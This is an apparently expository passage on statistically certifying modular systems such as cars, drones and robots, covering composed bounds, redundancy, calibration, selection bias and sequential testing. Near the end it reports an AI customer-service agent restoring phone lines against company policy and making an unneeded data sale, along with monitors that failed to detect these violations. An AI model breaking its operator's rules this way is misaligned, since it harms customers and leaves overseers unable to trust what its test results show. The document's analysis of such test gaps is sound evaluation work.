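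Module tests save money when a whole-system run costs much more than testing its parts. If the complete car needs a closed road, a second vehicle and a safety driver, one run might cost 1,000 units. The 299 runs would cost about ten times as much as the pooled module tests. A proof can save even more. If engineers prove that the controller always meets its specification, pooled tests of the other two modules cost only 600 units. In both cases, the engineers need a separate argument that r is close to zero.

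### How ScenicProver combines evidence

Vin and colleagues built ScenicProver to combine tests with evidence that takes fewer resources to obtain. The engineer describes the environment in Scenic, a programming language for random scenes, and gives each module a contract. The evidence for a contract can be a set of simulation runs, a proof checked by the program Lean 4, or an assumption the engineer enters.

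All three kinds of evidence have to meet one definition of soundness. Let V be the lower bound that a procedure reports for the probability that a contract holds. The procedure is sound at confidence c if

P(V ≤ P(contract holds)) ≥ c.

For simulation runs, V is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit. For a proof, V is 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it fails. For an assumption, the user enters V.

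If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, at confidences c₁ and c₂, then both hold together with

probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, at confidence c₁ · c₂.

The first part is the sum rule written with success probabilities. The product c₁ · c₂ relies on the framework's assumption that all evidence is independent.

That assumption may not hold when the tool uses the same simulation runs for several contracts. Vin and colleagues remark that each run provides evidence for every contract on the simulated components, but bounds from shared runs may be dependent. The engineer then has to add the confidence errors instead of multiplying the confidences, which lowers the combined confidence only slightly. For two contracts at 99.9% each, the combined confidence is 99.8% instead of 99.8001%. For ten, it is 99.0% instead of 99.0045%.

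### Emergency braking

In the first case study, a car must stay more than 5 metres behind the vehicle ahead. Its perception module takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The module's contract requires this median to be within 0.1 metres of the true distance. A Lean proof shows that the controller brakes fully whenever the estimated distance is too short. Vin and colleagues assume that the actuator, under full braking, slows the car as specified with 99% probability, at 99.9% confidence. They also assume that the speedometer is accurate.

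The baseline analysis tests perception on all kinds of scenes for 8 hours and gets a bound of 92.55% at 99.9% confidence. Combining this with the actuator's 99% gives 92.55% + 99% − 100% = 91.55%, at 99.8% confidence.

The improved analysis also assumes that the sensor manufacturers' guarantees hold. The radar is accurate if the vehicle ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser is accurate without rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are within 0.1 metres of the truth, so the median is too, whatever the camera's reading. About 35% of scenes meet both conditions. ScenicProver can check the weather and the vehicle's width before a simulation starts, so it counts these scenes as successes without simulating them. It does this with an operation that Vin and colleagues call a weak merge, which joins a contract for the guaranteed scenes to a contract for the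 rest. Each scene has to satisfy only the contract that applies to it.

| | Baseline | With sensor guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes drawn | 4,153 | 6,329 |
| Scenes simulated | 4,153 | 4,177 |
| Scenes left after discarding rejected ones | 3,594 | 5,519 |
| Perception violations | 220 | 197 |
| Perception bound (99.9% confidence) | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| System bound (99.8% confidence) | 91.55% | 94.59% |

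The gain of three percentage points comes from treating 1,876 unsimulated scenes as automatic successes. In the second campaign, perception violated its contract in 5.4% of the simulated scenes that count, and adding the unsimulated scenes lowers the rate to 3.6%.

These counts give reason to doubt the assumed guarantees. If perception never failed in the guaranteed scenes, all 220 baseline violations came from the other 65%, where the violation rate must then have been about 9%. The second campaign simulated only scenes without the guarantee and found 5.4%, and chance cannot plausibly explain the difference. The simulated sensors may sometimes have failed in conditions where the guarantees rule out failure, which would make 94.59% too high, or some setting may have changed between the campaigns. If the overall violation rate had stayed at the baseline's 6.1%, the additional scenes would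 have raised the system bound only to about 91.8%.

Vin and colleagues also report that 15 minutes with the sensor guarantees gave a stronger result than 8 hours of the baseline. At the second campaign's average rate, 15 minutes would produce about six violations and a perception bound of only about 90%, so luck probably contributed to this early lead.

The baseline is itself composed from a tested perception contract and an assumed actuator contract, although Vin and colleagues describe it as testing the system as a monolith. It counts a distance error of 0.2 metres as a failure even if the car then stops in time. A direct test of the whole system would count only the runs in which the car came too close. If that happened in none of the 3,594 runs, the bound would be 99.83% at 99.8% confidence. Even with 150 such runs, it would be about 94.8%, still above the composed result. The published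 comparison does not include this count, so the braking case does not show that composition gives a stronger claim than whole-system testing.

### A drone beside a wall

The second case study has a proper whole-system baseline. A simulated drone flies along a wall in wind. It must stay more than 1 metre from the wall and the floor, and it must move closer to either surface when it is far away. In 8 hours, Vin and colleagues simulated the complete drone 1,752 times without a violation, which shows with 99.9% confidence that the drone meets these requirements with a probability of at least 99.61%.

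Each run tests three requirements, and ScenicProver counts a run as clean only if all three hold. The joint bound is therefore 99.61%, the same as it would be for each requirement alone. Combining three separate bounds would have given 98.8% at 99.7% confidence.

The composed analysis again rests on assumptions about hardware:

- Satellite positioning is accurate to 0.3 metres when reception is good.
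- Camera-based motion tracking is equally accurate in horizontal winds of up to 6 metres per second.
- The drone follows its commands closely when the crosswind and the vertical wind are within stated limits.

Lean proofs show that the drone meets all its requirements when these assumptions and conditions hold, which they do in 53% of scenes. In the same 8 hours, ScenicProver counted 1,980 of these scenes as safe without simulating them, and simulated 1,738 other scenes without finding a violation. Together, these 3,718 samples give 99.81%, again at 99.9% confidence. The proofs did not add much work because Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote them in a few minutes. The braking proofs, written by hand, had taken much longer.

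If a share w of scenes needs no simulation, a budget of N simulations covers about N/(1 − w) scenes. If no simulation fails, the bound on the failure probability is then multiplied by 1 − w. For the drone, 1 − w is 0.47, so the bound falls from 0.39% to about 0.18%, close to the 0.19% implied by the reported 99.81%.

This gain is real only if the assumptions are very reliable. Suppose they fail in a share q of the scenes they cover, and that the drone breaks a requirement each time. The system's failure probability then rises by 0.53q, which cancels the whole gain once q reaches 0.39%. The omitted simulations could not have ruled this out. About 930 of the baseline's runs would have fallen in the covered conditions, and even if none had failed, they would only have shown that q is below 0.74% at 99.9% confidence. The composed claim is stronger only if the manufacturers have better evidence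 for the assumptions than the 8 hours of simulation would have given.

### Modules that must fail together

Redundancy gives a much larger gain but requires a stronger assumption. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, compare a system of separate modules with a single network trained end to end, which needs on the order of 1/ε test examples to bound its failure probability by ε. They argue that n examples can support a bound far below 1/n for the modular system if it fails only when several unlikely events happen together.

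Their example is a collision with an undetected vehicle. The detector has to miss a vehicle (event z₁), and that vehicle has to be in a dangerous position (event z₂). The probability of both is

P(z₁ and z₂) = P(z₂) · P(z₁ given z₂).

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the detector is no more likely to miss a vehicle in a dangerous position than one elsewhere. A dangerous vehicle is close, so it is easier to see, and unusual vehicles are more often at the side of the road. Under this assumption, the probability is at most P(z₁) · P(z₂). If a failure also requires a separate radar to miss the vehicle, the product gains another small factor.

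More generally, they call an event c-approximately independent of others if the occurrence of those others multiplies its probability by at most c. For T events that must all occur, the bound is

P(all occur) ≤ c^T · P(z₁) · … · P(z_T).

With three events, c = 1.1 and a probability of 10⁻⁶ each, this gives about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. The tests only have to bound each factor, with the confidence error divided by T. At 95% confidence, about 4.1 million examples are enough if none of the three events occurs in them. Showing a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁸ by testing the whole system directly would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ examples.

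A second lemma extends the argument to the whole system by adding up the failure probabilities of its parts and a residual. Its proof puts a factor of 2 before the sum, which is unnecessary under the ordinary sum rule. The residual matters more than this factor. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a sudden tyre explosion as an example and assume that the probability of such events is close enough to zero, but no car's tyres are reliable to one part in 10¹⁸. Redundancy lowers only the terms it applies to, so the residual soon dominates the system bound.

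The value of c is the other weak point. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, express the dependence as a correlation ρ between the failures of two networks. If each fails with a small probability p, then

P(both fail) ≈ p² + ρp,

so c is about 1 + ρ/p. For p = 10⁻⁶, c = 1.1 requires a correlation of at most 10⁻⁷. With a correlation of only 0.01, c is about 10,000, and the pair is only 100 times as reliable as one network.

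Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that it would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images to show directly that a perception system is sufficiently safer than human drivers. Using two independent networks would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of just 0.01 between them would raise it to 37 billion. The correlations in their experiments were far higher. Pairs of networks that recognised handwritten letters had a correlation of 0.71 when they learned from the same images and 0.58 when they learned from different ones. Changing the architecture made hardly any difference. Five networks that each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle had an average correlation of about 0.25. These are small tasks, and a camera and a radar differ more than two camera angles do, so the correlations between real sensors may differ from these figures.

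Testing whether module failures have a low correlation takes almost as much data as testing the whole system. For a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹, Gottschalk and colleagues' formula requires about 2.7 billion pairs of observations at 95% confidence, even if the true correlation is zero. A direct test of the system requires about 3 billion observations. The numbers are close because only joint failures provide evidence of dependence, and joint failures are as rare as system failures.

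Any argument that c is small must therefore rely on knowledge of the sensors. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues this way for three sensing subsystems that decide by majority. Suppose each misses a danger with probability at most p and reports a false one with probability at most p. The majority is wrong only if at least two subsystems make the same kind of error. There are three pairs and two kinds of error, so the probability of a majority error is at most 6cp². Verifying a target of 10⁻⁹ then takes on the order of 10⁵ examples instead of 10⁹.

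The physical argument is that different sensors fail for different reasons. Bad weather impairs cameras but not radar, and metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and laser scanners, but it tends to make cameras miss objects and laser scanners report objects that are not there. These differences make strong dependence less likely, but if an overlooked common cause made two subsystems miss the same danger in just one situation in 100 million, the system would fail ten times as often as the target allows.

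### Calibrating a chain from separate data

Sometimes only module data are available, because different teams develop the modules or privacy rules prevent them from sharing linked records. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence Calibration for Systems with Cascaded Predictive Modules*, studied this problem on a chain of two networks. The first estimates a depth map from a photograph of a room. The second predicts from two depth maps how much the two views overlap. One data set pairs photographs with true depth maps, and the other pairs true depth maps with true overlaps. The paper also includes a simulation of a simpler chain with artificial errors in the first module.

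Gong and colleagues wanted an interval around the final prediction that contains the true value 90% of the time. They calibrated it in five ways, using 500 samples for calibration and 5,000 for testing.

| Calibration | Simulated chain: coverage | Average width | Room images: coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second module only, weighted for changed inputs | 74.6% | 0.78 | 27.5% | 0.33 |
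| Second module only, adaptive method | 71.1% | 0.74 | 19.6% | 0.30 |
| End-to-end data | 89.8% | 1.10 | 90.9% | 1.14 |
| Separate data, errors added | 99.7% | 2.01 | 99.6% | 1.50 |
| Separate data, errors added within clusters | 94.5% | 1.37 | 90.8% | 1.22 |

Calibrating only the second module failed badly, even with a method that corrects for changes in its inputs. The method accounts for estimated depth maps looking different from true ones, but a wrong depth map also implies a different overlap, which the method does not correct for. If the first network gets the depth of a room wrong, the second can predict the overlap for that depth perfectly and still be wrong about the room. The second module's guarantee assumes a correct depth map, and its calibration data contain no information about how often that assumption fails.

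Gong and colleagues' remedy is to bound the chain's error by a sum of two errors:

1. On the first data set, run the second module on both the estimated and the true depth maps, and record how much its output changes. Call this change U.
2. On the second data set, record the second module's error when it receives the true depth maps. Call this W.
3. Divide the permitted 10% failure probability between a limit on U and a limit on W, choosing the division that gives the smallest sum.

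The triangle inequality implies that the chain's error never exceeds U + W, and the union bound implies that both limits hold together at least 90% of the time. This applies the failure layer of the sum rule to errors instead of violations. The resulting intervals were safe but 32% to 83% wider than those from end-to-end data.

Calibrating within clusters of similar depth maps brought the widths much closer to the end-to-end result. But the clusters averaged only about ten samples, and the standard conformal rule needs at least 19 for a finite limit at a 5% failure share, so these coverage figures are encouraging but carry no guarantee. In both experiments, end-to-end data gave the narrowest intervals among those whose coverage met the target or fell short by only a fraction of a percentage point.

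### Reusing results after a change

Whole-system test results apply only to the system tested. If the engineer replaces the perception network, the 1,000 clean runs of the old car no longer bound the failure probability of the new one. Vin and colleagues point out that with separate module tests, only the changed components need new evidence. At the costs used above, 1,000 new perception runs cost 1,000 units, compared with 102,000 for 1,000 new whole-system runs.

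When failures are rare, retesting the whole system may be impossible. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) compares one sensing system that must average 10⁸ hours between failures with independent subsystems that need only 10⁴ hours each. A fleet of 100 vehicles could demonstrate the lower figure in a few months. Testing of the single system would have to start again after every software update, so developers could never finish it while they were still improving the system.

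However, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* limits each certificate to the mix of missions, model versions and arrangement of agents used in its tests. A new perception network, like a new controller, can change how often each situation occurs. The old bounds on planning and control then apply only if they hold for every input the new network can produce, or if the engineer shows that the mix of inputs has not changed. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* warns that even small changes to a system's architecture or functions can change its behaviour substantially. It also reviews ways to shorten road testing, including redundancy and the use of earlier results, and finds none that can fully replace driving the complete vehicle.

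## What can make the stated confidence wrong?

The confidence error δ covers only the chance of an unlucky sample of test runs. Its calculation assumes that the engineer fixes the module and the number of runs in advance, draws the runs independently from the conditions of use, and recognises every violation. If one of these assumptions fails, the true chance of a false bound can be far above δ. A failed assumption for one module is enough to weaken the claim about the whole system, because the sum rule holds only if every module's bound is correct.

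### Choosing the best of several candidates

Suppose a module violates its specification on 1% of runs. The probability that it completes 300 test runs without a violation is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. If that happens, an engineer using 95% confidence will state a false upper bound on the violation probability, just below 1%. If a team instead trains 20 such modules and tests each on its own 300 runs, the probability that at least one has no violations is 1 − 0.951^20, or 63%. A team that picks a module with no violations and claims 95% confidence ignores the chances that the other 19 had to pass by luck.

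The same figure applies to a team that retrains its module after every failed test and stops at the first version that passes. If 20 versions in a row each have a violation probability of 1%, the team has a 63% chance of certifying one of them.

In the three-module car with a Bonferroni split, each bound has a confidence error of 1.67%. If the perception bound comes from the best of 20 independently tested candidates, the probability that it is false can be as high as 28.5%. The confidence in the system bound then falls from 95% to 68%.

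Dividing δ by 20 restores the guarantee, but each candidate then needs 597 clean runs, or 11,940 in total. Choosing a module on one set of runs and certifying it on another usually takes fewer runs. With 100 runs per candidate for the choice and 299 new runs for the winner, the team needs 2,299. The second test can use the whole δ because the team fixed the module before that test began. If the winner fails, any further attempt needs a share of δ that the team set aside beforehand.

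*You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) describes an AI agent that repeatedly tried to improve a policy for a simulated robot and scored each attempt on 100 episodes. The best version scored 63%, but it succeeded in only 56.5% of episodes when tested on 1,200. Yu calculates that the best of 27 such scores is too high by 9.8 percentage points on average. A score from 100 episodes has a standard error of about 5 points, and the highest of 27 scores is typically about two standard errors above the true rate.

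Calibrated thresholds have the same problem. Suppose three perception networks have equally large errors, and an engineer sets each network's threshold at the largest score in its own 59 calibration runs. Each threshold has a 4.8% chance of covering less than 95% of future runs. If the engineer keeps the network with the smallest threshold, that chance rises to 13.9%. Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues likewise warn in *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) that choosing the smallest of several valid prediction sets can invalidate the coverage guarantee.

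*Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (2024) attributes the loss to choosing the model using the calibration cases but not the new case, which means the new case is no longer interchangeable with them. The paper proposes trying every possible answer for the new case, each time adding the completed case to the calibration data and choosing the model using all n + 1 cases. A simpler remedy is to calibrate one margin for all the options at once, as Bray and Cheng did for their robot's shapes.

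### Stopping when the result looks good

An engineer who must show that p is below 1% might not fix the number of runs at all. After every run, the engineer computes the Clopper–Pearson bound at 95% confidence, and stops as soon as it falls below 1%. With no violations this happens after 299 runs, and with one violation after 473. Each of these tests is valid alone, but the engineer accepts the module at the first one it passes. For a module with a true p of exactly 1%, the chance of a false bound grows as follows:

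| Violations so far | Runs at which the bound falls below 1% | Chance of acceptance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 473 | 7.6% |
| 2 | 628 | 9.3% |
| 3 | 773 | 10.7% |

The chance that at least one interval excludes the true value keeps rising as the engineer continues sampling and checking. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that this probability can be 1 if the engineer checks the usual fixed-sample intervals after every sample indefinitely.

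*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) found that a standard fixed-sample test for comparing two robot policies exceeded its permitted error rate when evaluators applied it repeatedly as trials came in. *AnyRank* (2026) warns that stopping robot trials early can cause the same problem. Yu simulated a comparison of two equally good policies, checking the data after every 100 episodes, up to a limit of 1,200. An ordinary test with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly favoured the new policy in 16.1% of the simulations.

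Some verification software has this fault built in. Many statistical model checkers let the user specify how narrow the confidence interval should be, then choose the number of runs automatically. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) found in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that only 2 of 10 tools with this option used a sound method by default. One unsound method recomputes a Clopper–Pearson interval after each run and stops when it is narrow enough. The interval is narrower when the observed rate is close to 0 or 1, so the same chance variation that distorts the estimate also affects when the runs stop.

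The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance. Clopper–Pearson intervals are widest when half of the runs succeed, so Budde and colleagues compute the number needed in that case. An interval of ±1 percentage point at 95% confidence requires 9,701 runs, or 18,445 with the more conservative formula in the two sound tools. An engineer can often reduce the number of runs further by using part of δ for a rough first estimate, and then fixing the number of further runs for the worst rate within that estimate.

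### Bounds that stay valid at every look

A confidence sequence lets the engineer check the results after every run. It gives a new interval each time, and with probability at least 1 − δ all of the intervals contain the true value, however long the tests continue. The engineer can therefore stop testing at any point and for any reason.

One way to build such a sequence is to divide δ among the planned looks at the data, as with repeated certificates for a changing module. Planning fewer looks leaves more of δ for each, but the engineer may have to keep testing long after the data are sufficient.

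Another way treats the test as a series of bets. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, give an example in which a robot must show that it ends up closer to an obstacle than predicted on fewer than 10% of steps:

1. Start with an evidence score of 1.
2. Multiply the score by 1.05 after a step without a violation and by 0.55 after a violation.
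3. Certify the robot when the score reaches 1/δ, which is 20 at 95% confidence.

If the true violation probability is 10% or more, the average multiplier is at most 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the expected score never rises above 1. Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to a whole sequence, then implies that the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

With the cautious bet, the robot needs 62 clean steps, compared with 29 in a test of fixed length. Each violation adds about 12 clean steps to that total, but the test can continue. A bolder bet with a multiplier of 1.11 would also need only 29 clean steps, but its score would drop to zero at the first violation and stay there. For the client's limit of 1%, an equally cautious bet requires 601 clean runs instead of 299, and each violation adds about 137.

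Kueffner and colleagues compare many such methods for learning the transition probabilities of a system model. Most earlier work on this task repeatedly sampled, computed intervals and checked whether they were narrow enough, using the full δ each time, which invalidates its proofs of correctness. An earlier method that did divide δ needed about 50 times as many samples, on average, as Kueffner and colleagues' new implementation.

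A confidence region that holds at all times can also protect against error from selecting results after seeing the data. In *Sequential Certification of Partially Identified Product Targets* (2026), such a region lets an auditor use the data to choose both when to stop and which answer to report, without dividing δ any further.

### Runs that resemble one another

Confidence sequences can still give wrong results when the data are dependent. Yu's always-valid tests wrongly favoured the new policy in less than 1% of simulations when any unusual conditions affected both policies equally. When each policy had its own good and bad sessions, so that all of its episodes in a session improved or worsened together, the error rate rose to between 11.8% and 50.5%. Yu therefore recommends comparing policies on the same starting states in the same evaluation.

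The test of Trakas and colleagues remains valid when steps depend on one another, but it supports a weaker conclusion. A certificate then means that at some step during the test, the risk given everything that had happened up to that point was below the limit. It does not identify the step or guarantee that the risk is still low.

In Huang's customer-service data, treating the 456 clean runs of 114 tasks as independent lowered the bound from 2.6% to 0.66%. But suppose that 1% of all tasks make the agent break the rule every time, and the rest never do. A random set of 114 tasks contains no tasks of the first kind with probability 0.99^114, or 32%. All 456 runs are then clean, and the 0.66% bound is false because the true failure rate is 1%.

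More repetitions don't help in this example. A hundred trials per task would give 11,400 runs, but still a 32% chance of missing every difficult task. The assessor needs 456 different tasks to support a bound of 0.66% without assuming anything about how trials are related.

However, repeating a trial can give a different result. When Yu reran 100 simulated episodes from the same starting states with the same random seed, 22 had a different outcome, although the overall success rate was unchanged. Repetitions can therefore show how much results vary on one task, but an assessor needs a statistical model of the dependence between trials to count them as extra evidence about other tasks.

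Even the 2.6% bound holds only if the tasks are a random sample of those the agent will meet in use. A published benchmark does not specify the distribution of those tasks, so Huang lists the limit on the agent's failure risk as not established.

### Violations that the tests miss

A test can bound only the failures it detects. The customer-service benchmark passed most of the runs in which the agent restored a phone line against company policy, so a claim about violations also needs a bound on the violations the test misses. Under Huang's Proposition 5, a bound on detected failures gives no useful bound on violations unless some relation between the two is known. In the extreme case, every run contains a violation and the test detects none. More runs of the same test would then lower the claimed failure probability, but the claim would still be false.

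A monitor trained on the test's verdicts also misses the failures that the test misses. Huang trained a simple monitor to raise an alarm during a run that the benchmark would later fail. It detected 161 of the 231 failed runs, but none of the 30 runs that broke the rule about restoring lines. When Huang trained it on violations of that rule instead, it detected 22 of the 30, but it also raised 42 alarms on runs that did not break the rule.

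A complete check of the written rules can also miss what the rules were meant to prevent. In one run, the agent found that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes and said that there was plenty left. It then charged the customer two dollars for more data. The sale followed the rule, which requires the agent to check usage before selling data. A bound on violations of this rule therefore gives no bound on unnecessary sales.

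Suppose the car's automatic check recognises at least 80% of perception violations, and 1,000 test runs produce no alarm. The bound on detected violations is 0.30%, so the bound on all violations is 0.30%/0.8, or 0.37%. The engineer can estimate the 80% from recordings with known violations, but those violations must resemble the ones that occur in use, and the estimate needs its own share of δ. Alternatively, people can review a random sample of runs. If they reliably recognise violations and find none in 300 runs, the bound is 0.99% at 95% confidence, without any assumption about the automatic check.

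### Modules tested on cleaner inputs than they receive

Suppose the engineer tests the car's planner with true distances from a simulator. In the car, it receives estimates from the perception module, which may be wrong by up to half a metre without violating the perception specification. Suppose the estimate is wrong by more than 0.3 metres on 10% of runs, and that the planner leaves too little room on 5% of those runs but on only 0.1% of the others. Its violation probability in the car is then

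0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.59%.

A bound of 0.30% from 1,000 runs without a failure, all using true distances, can be wrong for the car even if it is correct for the test inputs. More such runs would lower the stated bound without correcting this error. The sum rule does not account for the error either, because the perception module is within its specification and so contributes no violation.

The engineer can correct the test by running the real perception module on recorded sensor data and passing its estimates to the planner. The bound then applies only to that perception module and that mix of roads. Testing the planner on the worst estimates its contract allows would give a bound that still holds if the perception module changes, but the engineer has to know which estimates are worst. If the planner only computes a stopping distance, the worst estimate is probably the largest permitted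 overestimate, but if the planner is a neural network, the worst estimate may be hard to find.

### Allowing for a shift in conditions

If the engineer can limit how much the conditions of use differ from the test conditions, a bound can include the difference. Suppose no event is more than τ more probable in use than in the tests. Then

P(violation in use) ≤ ε + τ.

The confidence remains 1 − δ if τ is known. A shift of one percentage point raises the car's perception bound from 0.30% to 1.30%, and more tests under the old conditions cannot bring it below 1%.

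A limit on ratios can give a tighter bound for rare failures. If no kind of run is more than w times as common in use as in the tests, the violation probability is at most w · ε. With w = 3, the bound of 0.30% becomes 0.90%, and further tests can still reduce it. But the ratio has no finite limit if some conditions found in use never occur in the tests, such as snow for a car tested only in summer.

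Shift-robust calibration uses these limits to calibrate the threshold for a smaller failure probability than the client permits. Without a shift, setting the threshold at the largest score takes 59 runs for 95% coverage at 95% confidence. If the shift can add two percentage points to the failure probability, the target rises to 97% coverage, which takes 99 runs. If it can double the frequency of some conditions, the target is 97.5%, which takes 119 runs. The threshold is also likely to be higher, which makes the system more cautious.

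Trakas and colleagues reserve part of ε in this way for a robot that crosses a simulated maze. The robot keeps a safety margin for errors in its motion model, and the error may exceed that margin with a probability of at most 30% at each step. Tests must certify a margin at 25%, which leaves five percentage points for any increase in risk after the test. The controller uses a certified margin only while a calculated upper limit on that increase is at most five points. Otherwise it looks for another certificate or returns to a margin known to be safe.

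The size of the robot's margin depends on how precisely the engineer can bound the shift. With five points reserved, the average margin was 97% of the largest one under the crudest bound, so the tests hardly helped, and 52% under a bound that took account of nearby obstacles. With ten points reserved, the figures were 82% and 61%. A larger reserve lets the controller use old certificates for longer but makes new ones harder to obtain.

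### Simulation and the real world

A bound estimated from simulation applies only to the simulated environment. Vin and colleagues state that their own tool's probabilities are relative to a given model of the environment. If simulated fog never produces a certain sensor fault, even a million runs without a failure provide no evidence about that fault.

Bray and Cheng tested how much a wrong model can matter by using a second simulator in place of reality. Their robot predicts how a new shape will move with a simulator that assumes motor torque falls linearly as speed rises. In the second simulator, the motors deviated from this linear relationship. At the largest deviation, a method that assumed linearity approved an unsafe shape in 34.5% of episodes. Adding a margin calibrated on linear motors reduced this to 1.2%. The margin was wide enough in this experiment, but its guarantee did not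 cover motors unlike those used for calibration.

An engineer can check a simulator by reproducing real runs in it. The probability of a real violation is at most the probability of a simulated one, plus the probability that a real run contains a violation but its simulated copy does not. Simulation can make the bound on the first term very small with little effort. Bounding the second term requires real runs, and 300 runs without such a mismatch only limit it to 0.99% at 95% confidence. If those 300 real runs contained no violation, they would support the same 0.99% bound on the probability of a real violation without the simulator.
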